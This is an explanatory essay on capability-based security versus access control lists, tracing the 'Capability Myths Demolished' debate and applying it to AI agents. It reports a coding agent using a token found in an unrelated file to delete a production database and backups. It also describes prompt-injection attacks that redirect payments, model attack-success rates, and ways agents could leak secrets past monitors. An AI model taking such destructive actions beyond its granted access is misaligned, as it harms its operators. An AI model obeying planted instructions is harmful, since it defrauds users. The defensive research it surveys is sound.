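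Forwarders need Property E, "composability of authorities", which means that resources are also subjects. F is a resource to Bob, who sends it messages, but it must also act as a subject to pass them on. In the keys model, doors can't hold keys, so Alice can't build a door that opens another door. She has to give Bob a copy of the real key instead.

Miller and colleagues said that their revocation method works only where objects interact through messages. CHERI, a current hardware design, adds capabilities to a processor's instruction set, and *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025) describes efforts to run Linux on it. CHERI's capabilities give access to regions of memory, which a program reads directly instead of sending a message, so there is no obvious place for a forwarder. *Capstone* (2023), which proposes an alternative, states that CHERI-style capabilities generally allow only irrevocable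 delegation.

Even where forwarders work, Alice has to plan ahead. If she gives Bob a direct reference to Carol, she cannot revoke it later, whereas the owner of a file with an ACL can remove Bob from the list at any time.

Revocation also can't recover data that Bob has already copied. Karger recognised the same problem in his own design, where a user who can't keep a capability to a file can still have a dishonest program copy the file's contents to another file.

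Revocation can also fail when a reference passes through the forwarder. Suppose Carol is a folder and Bob asks for one of her files through F. If the reply contains a direct reference to the file, Bob can keep using it after Alice has shut down R. Miller and Shapiro acknowledge a related gap in their simple forwarder, which assumes that Carol won't give her clients direct access to herself. To close such gaps, a forwarder has to wrap every reference that passes through it in another forwarder, so that one command disables them all.

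Forwarders also make it harder to find out who has access. In 1984, Karger and Andrew Herbert wanted to give a security officer a list of everyone who could use a compromised object. Bob wouldn't be on the list for Carol, because he only has a reference to F. Miller and Shapiro take this as proof that such lists are misleading, since Alice was following good practice when she limited Bob's access. Their point is fair, but the officer still needs to know who can use Carol, and finding out now requires understanding what F does.

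### The seven properties and the word "capability"

Miller and colleagues bring the argument together in a table. The last two rows here restate their verdicts on the myths.

| Property | ACLs | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | no (impossible) | unspecified (possible) | no | yes |
| B. Dynamic subject creation | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
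| C. Authority managed by subject | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
| D. No ambient authority | no | no | yes | yes |
| E. Resources are also subjects | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| G. Dynamic resource creation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Can access be revoked?* | yes | no | no | yes |
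| *Can authority be confined?* | yes | no | no | yes |

Miller, Yee and Shapiro derive their verdicts from two rules. Access is irrevocable in a system that has B but not E, and authority cannot be confined in a system that has B but not F. For capabilities as rows, E and F are "unspecified", so a system of that kind might have both, and the rules don't justify a flat "no". POSIX capabilities, the nearest real example, have B and C but lack A, D, E and G, and ACLs control their delegation. The authors rate access under POSIX capabilities as irrevocable and call confinement "unclear".

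The revocation rule also seems to depend on the wrong property. Under an ACL, a file's owner can withdraw access because the owner controls the list, which is a matter of Property C, not B. The table can't show the difference because B and C have the same value in every column. UserFS, the Linux extension that lets programs create user IDs, does show it. UserFS has B and its files are not subjects, so under the rule, access to them should be irrevocable, but a file's owner can still remove an ID from the file's permissions. The rule works better as "C but not E".

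"Capability Myths Demolished" calls object capabilities the "true" model on the grounds that all the major systems use object references. This is hard to defend given the paper's own examples, which include Amoeba, where it agrees that Boebert's attack works.

Another is a Monash University system that they credit with all seven properties. As Karger describes it, each capability contains a password, and the operating system gives every process a secret "lockword". When a process tries to use a write capability, the system combines the password with the lockword. If a Trojan horse picks up a write capability that its creator didn't prepare for it, the result is wrong and the write fails. Possessing a capability is therefore not enough to use it, and Karger considered this equivalent to his own modified design. So Miller, Yee and Shapiro's examples of the "true" model include one system that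 fails to confine authority and another that confines it with the kind of extra check they thought unnecessary.

The paper's main refutation doesn't depend on the definition. The myths are that capability systems cannot confine or revoke authority, and KeyKOS disproves them because it does both. The definition also suggests that anything properly called a capability system can do the same, but Amoeba and CHERI are reasons to check a system's design before assuming so.

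## Reception among security specialists and use in arguments about AI agents

USENIX Security rejected "Capability Myths Demolished" in March 2003. Miller then pointed people to a public mailing-list thread that began with the text of the rejection, and invited them to use it to discuss "our failure to convince". In 2009 he was still recommending the reviews, "especially Boebert's criticisms". The paper criticizes Boebert's 1984 argument at length, so it seems that Boebert himself commented on the submission. *ACLs don't*, the report that attributed some common attacks on websites to access control lists, was also rejected, by the 2009 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

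### The W3C exchange

In December 2009 the dispute reached a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where people from several browser companies were working on standards for web applications. Adam Barth doubted that a committee could design around a difference in security philosophy that went back to the 1970s, and thought scientists were better equipped to debate it. Miller (2009), by then at Google, replied that as far as he could tell the debate in the scientific literature had already ended. He listed the 2003 report, the EROS proof, his own thesis and two later works, and asked for any published answer to them. If there was none, he saw three possible reasons: researchers were worse at this debate than the people on the list, the case against the refutations was too obvious to need stating, or nobody had found a flaw in them. He attributed the silence to "ignorance and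 avoidance".

Maciej Stachowiak of Apple answered within two hours. Stachowiak (2009) wrote that the works on the list mostly concerned whether capability systems had particular technical flaws and could do what ACL systems do, and that this did not settle how to design security systems in general. He added that the web did not try to enforce the *-property, the military rule against writing secrets to lower levels, though he admitted he had learned what it was only minutes earlier. If a theoretical result affected one of the group's protocols, he wanted someone to explain how.

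Stachowiak was right that refuting a claim that something is impossible doesn't show that anyone should build it. But "Capability Myths Demolished" also argues that capabilities are better at preventing confused deputies, which it says are common on the web. That argument was relevant to the group's work, but Miller mentioned it only once, in passing, in a message that referred to Boebert several times.

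### Horton and the question of blame

The 2003 report had not addressed another old criticism, that a record of a capability's use doesn't show who was responsible, because a capability works for whoever holds it. An ACL system can tag each action with a user account, which lets an administrator find the culprit and suspend the account. In 2007, *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp) proposed a protocol called Horton to give capability systems the same ability.

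Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each run their own software and don't trust one another. Alice already uses services from both Bob and Carol. Her messages to Bob pass through two intermediate objects, one on her side labelled "Bob" and one on his side labelled "Alice". Each side can keep a log, and either can shut off its own object to end the relationship.

The harder case comes when Alice wants to share her access to Carol with Bob. If she gives him her own connection, Carol will blame her for whatever he does. Under Horton:

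1. Alice asks Carol for a new connection for Bob.
2. Carol creates one, labels it "Bob" and seals it so that only Bob can open it.
3. Alice passes the sealed connection to Bob and tells him it comes from Carol.
4. Bob opens it through an exchange that only Carol can complete, and labels his end "Carol".

The seal prevents Alice from using the new connection herself and leaving Bob to take the blame. The exchange prevents her from giving Bob a connection of her own and calling it Carol's. Carol can later revoke Bob's access without affecting Alice's.

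Alice can skip these steps, but if she does, Carol holds her responsible. Until Carol has independent reason to think otherwise, she also has to allow that "Bob" may be Alice under another name. Alan Karp, one of Horton's designers, wrote in the online discussion *A thought on principals* (2025) that assigning responsibility is more direct when the capabilities are certificates.

In the 2015 discussion in which Leichter criticised the paper, one participant complained that capability systems cannot show who could have read a file, and another recommended Horton. Horton records who used a resource, not who could have used it, so its logs would help to trace a known leak but would not give a security officer a list of everyone with access.

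### Teaching

University courses covered the paper despite its rejection. Purdue University's 2006 lecture slides, *Capability-Based Systems*, include it after Hardy's article on the confused deputy and an overview of KeyKOS. The lecturer wrote "Is this a feature or a bug?" beside Property A, under which anyone who can point to a resource can also use it. The lecturer also doubted that capability systems could handle ordinary file sharing between users, and left open whether they were fundamentally better than Unix. A University of Minnesota course still had the paper on its list in autumn 2024.

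By 2019 the refutations were standard in some academic summaries. Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, repeats all three without objection. He also notes that programmers seldom use object capabilities, mostly because the model forbids global variables, which are convenient.

### AI agents as confused deputies

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running code or directing other models. It often works with its user's credentials while reading text from people the user has never met. Someone can plant instructions in that text, and the model may follow them. This technique is called prompt injection. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an email inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source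 of hostile instructions.

Tymshare's compiler was in a similar position, since it had its own permission to write to a directory and took a file name from a customer. The agent's position is worse in one way, because a stranger's email can mislead it about what it should be doing, while the customer could mislead the compiler only about which file to write.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. He uses "capability" to mean a tool that the software makes available to the model. By default, all three controlled which tools an agent could call, but none had a built-in check on whether a particular call, with its amount and recipient, was authorised.

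To demonstrate the gap, he wrote a fixed model output containing a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal code carried out the request on a mock payment system. When he added a checker that compared the account with a list kept by the operator, it blocked the same request. He also reported how often 27 models attempted unauthorised actions when planted text presented the action as part of the user's task. The 15 flagship models did so in 19% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper models in 60%.

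His checker is closer to an access control list than to a capability, because the model can still name any account and the checker then checks that name against a separate list. So an agent's designer can close this gap without adopting capabilities.

### An agent that reads email and pays bills

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the month's bills, which arrive by email. In the simplest set-up, one model has access to both the inbox and a payment tool that accepts any account number. A stranger's email that gives a new account number then works like the customer's request that named BILL, because the stranger names the account and the agent supplies the authority to pay it.

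The 2003 report does not discuss AI, but its properties suggest a safer arrangement:

1. The user's software starts two sub-agents as separate subjects (Property B). The reader gets read-only access to the inbox. The payer gets one reference for each supplier the user has approved, and each reference can only pay that supplier.
2. Neither sub-agent has a reference to the other, so neither can pass on its access (Property F). They share only a form, in which the reader picks a supplier from a fixed list and enters an amount.
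3. The payer's references lead to forwarders, which refuse any payment above a set limit. The user's software can shut the forwarders off, and does so when the task ends or the user cancels it.

The stranger's account number now has no effect, because the form has no place for it and the payer has no reference to that account (Property A). If the payer starts a helper and shares its access, the helper loses that access when the forwarders shut down.

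An ACL system could also give each sub-agent its own identity, as newer systems do for processes. But the Decentralized Identity Foundation notes that AI agents sometimes run for only a few seconds, and the payment service would have to keep updating its list as they start and stop.

The arrangement doesn't stop every fraud. A stranger could send a false invoice in a real supplier's name, and the reader might enter the wrong amount. The payer would then use the right reference for its intended purpose and still pay too much. Rajani and colleagues called this implicit designation. The forwarder's limit reduces the loss.

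### Three systems and three meanings of "capability"

TACIT is the closest of the recent systems to the 2003 model. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues built it at the Swiss university EPFL and describe it in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). They use "capability" in the object-capability sense. Instead of calling tools directly, the agent writes short programs in Scala, and a compiler rejects any program that uses a capability its types do not declare.

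In one of their examples, an agent has to compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The contracts arrive in a container that the agent's code cannot open. The code can pass the container a function to apply to the text, but only one that holds no capabilities and so cannot write a file or contact the network. A separate model with no tools writes the summary, so the main model never needs to see the contracts. In their experiments, agents wrote programs of this kind with no significant loss in task performance, and the compiler reliably blocked leaks and harmful side effects.

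In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a capability is a signed token that a policy engine issues when an agent asks to use a tool. The token specifies the agent, session, action and resource, and expires quickly. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. An AGENTCAP token resembles the certificates that Miller and colleagues classed as keys, except that another agent cannot use a copy.

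They tested the system with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on two collections of simulated attacks, AgentDojo (949 attacked cases) and InjecAgent (1,054). The system reduced the rate of successful attacks for both models on both collections, and reduced it to zero for GPT-5.4. They ran each condition once, so the results don't show how much the rates vary between runs.

In the banking policy, the token covers the whole transfer service, so the token alone would authorise a payment to an attacker as well as one to a landlord. The system therefore also records where the recipient's details came from, and refuses the payment if they appear only in untrusted text. Rajani and colleagues had reached a similar solution in 2016.

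*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that hand work to other agents. A capability in this system is an entry in a table that a monitor keeps outside the model. The entry specifies who holds the capability, for what purpose, which kinds of data the holder may move and where the holder may send them. An agent can give a sub-agent only an equal or narrower set of these permissions, and revoking an entry also revokes everything derived from it. This has much the same effect as Alice's forwarder, but the monitor checks the table instead of relaying messages. The monitor also checks that the agent making the request is the recorded holder, so possessing a capability is not enough to use it.

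They built 45 attack cases by combining five office tasks, three places to plant instructions and three kinds of violation. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the cases, and the monitor blocked it every time. In a separate set of 90 longer runs, the leakage rate fell from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed every task.

The 2003 report has influenced work on AI agents mostly indirectly. Odersky and colleagues cite it, but Kabbinamakki Suresh, Gao and Mellafe Zuvic take the confused deputy from Hardy's article. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), about a system for restricting coding agents, cites Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*. Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) credits Miller's thesis and Hardy. It compares his approach to CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that derives the agent's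 plan from the user's request so that text the agent reads later cannot change the plan.

Tallam's own rule departs from the object-capability model by limiting an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain that delegated the task. At Tymshare, it would stop customers from overwriting BILL, but it would also stop the compiler from recording their bills, because customers had no permission to write to that file. Object capabilities let the compiler keep its own authority and use it for its own purpose.

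### Keys in text, misuse and hidden channels

Many agents use access keys that are strings of characters. Miller and colleagues accepted that Boebert's attack works in any system that does not distinguish the transfer of a capability from the transfer of data. They did not discuss language models, but an agent that can read its access key as text meets this condition, because the model can copy the key into an email, a file or a message to another agent, and anyone who reads it can use it. In TACIT, by contrast, the model refers to a capability by the name of a program variable, and that name is useless outside the program.

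An access key stored as text can lead to damage even without an attacker, as a case from April 2026 shows. DZone's *Designing Safe Agent Permissions*, relying on the founder's account, reports that a coding agent at the software firm PocketOS ran into a problem with its credentials during a routine task. The agent searched the company's code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database and its backups. The token gave broad control over the company's hosting. Narrower permissions would have limited the harm, as would keeping the token out of files the agent could read.

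Capabilities also do little to stop an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that if an agent is allowed to send data somewhere outsiders can observe, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what it sends can prevent a leak. For example, an agent with permission to post comments on a public code repository could put a secret in a comment. The researchers recommend combining capabilities with checks on content.

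Finally, confinement depends on knowing every channel through which information can pass. In the bill-paying example, a notes file that both sub-agents could edit would let the reader pass a stranger's instructions to the payer, whatever the form allowed. Odersky and colleagues had to deal with a less obvious channel, error messages, which can contain confidential data. TACIT catches these errors and treats them as ordinary values that it can keep inside the container. Its compiler cannot check whether the separate summarising model retains information from one contract when answering a later question, so whoever runs that model has to make sure it does not.
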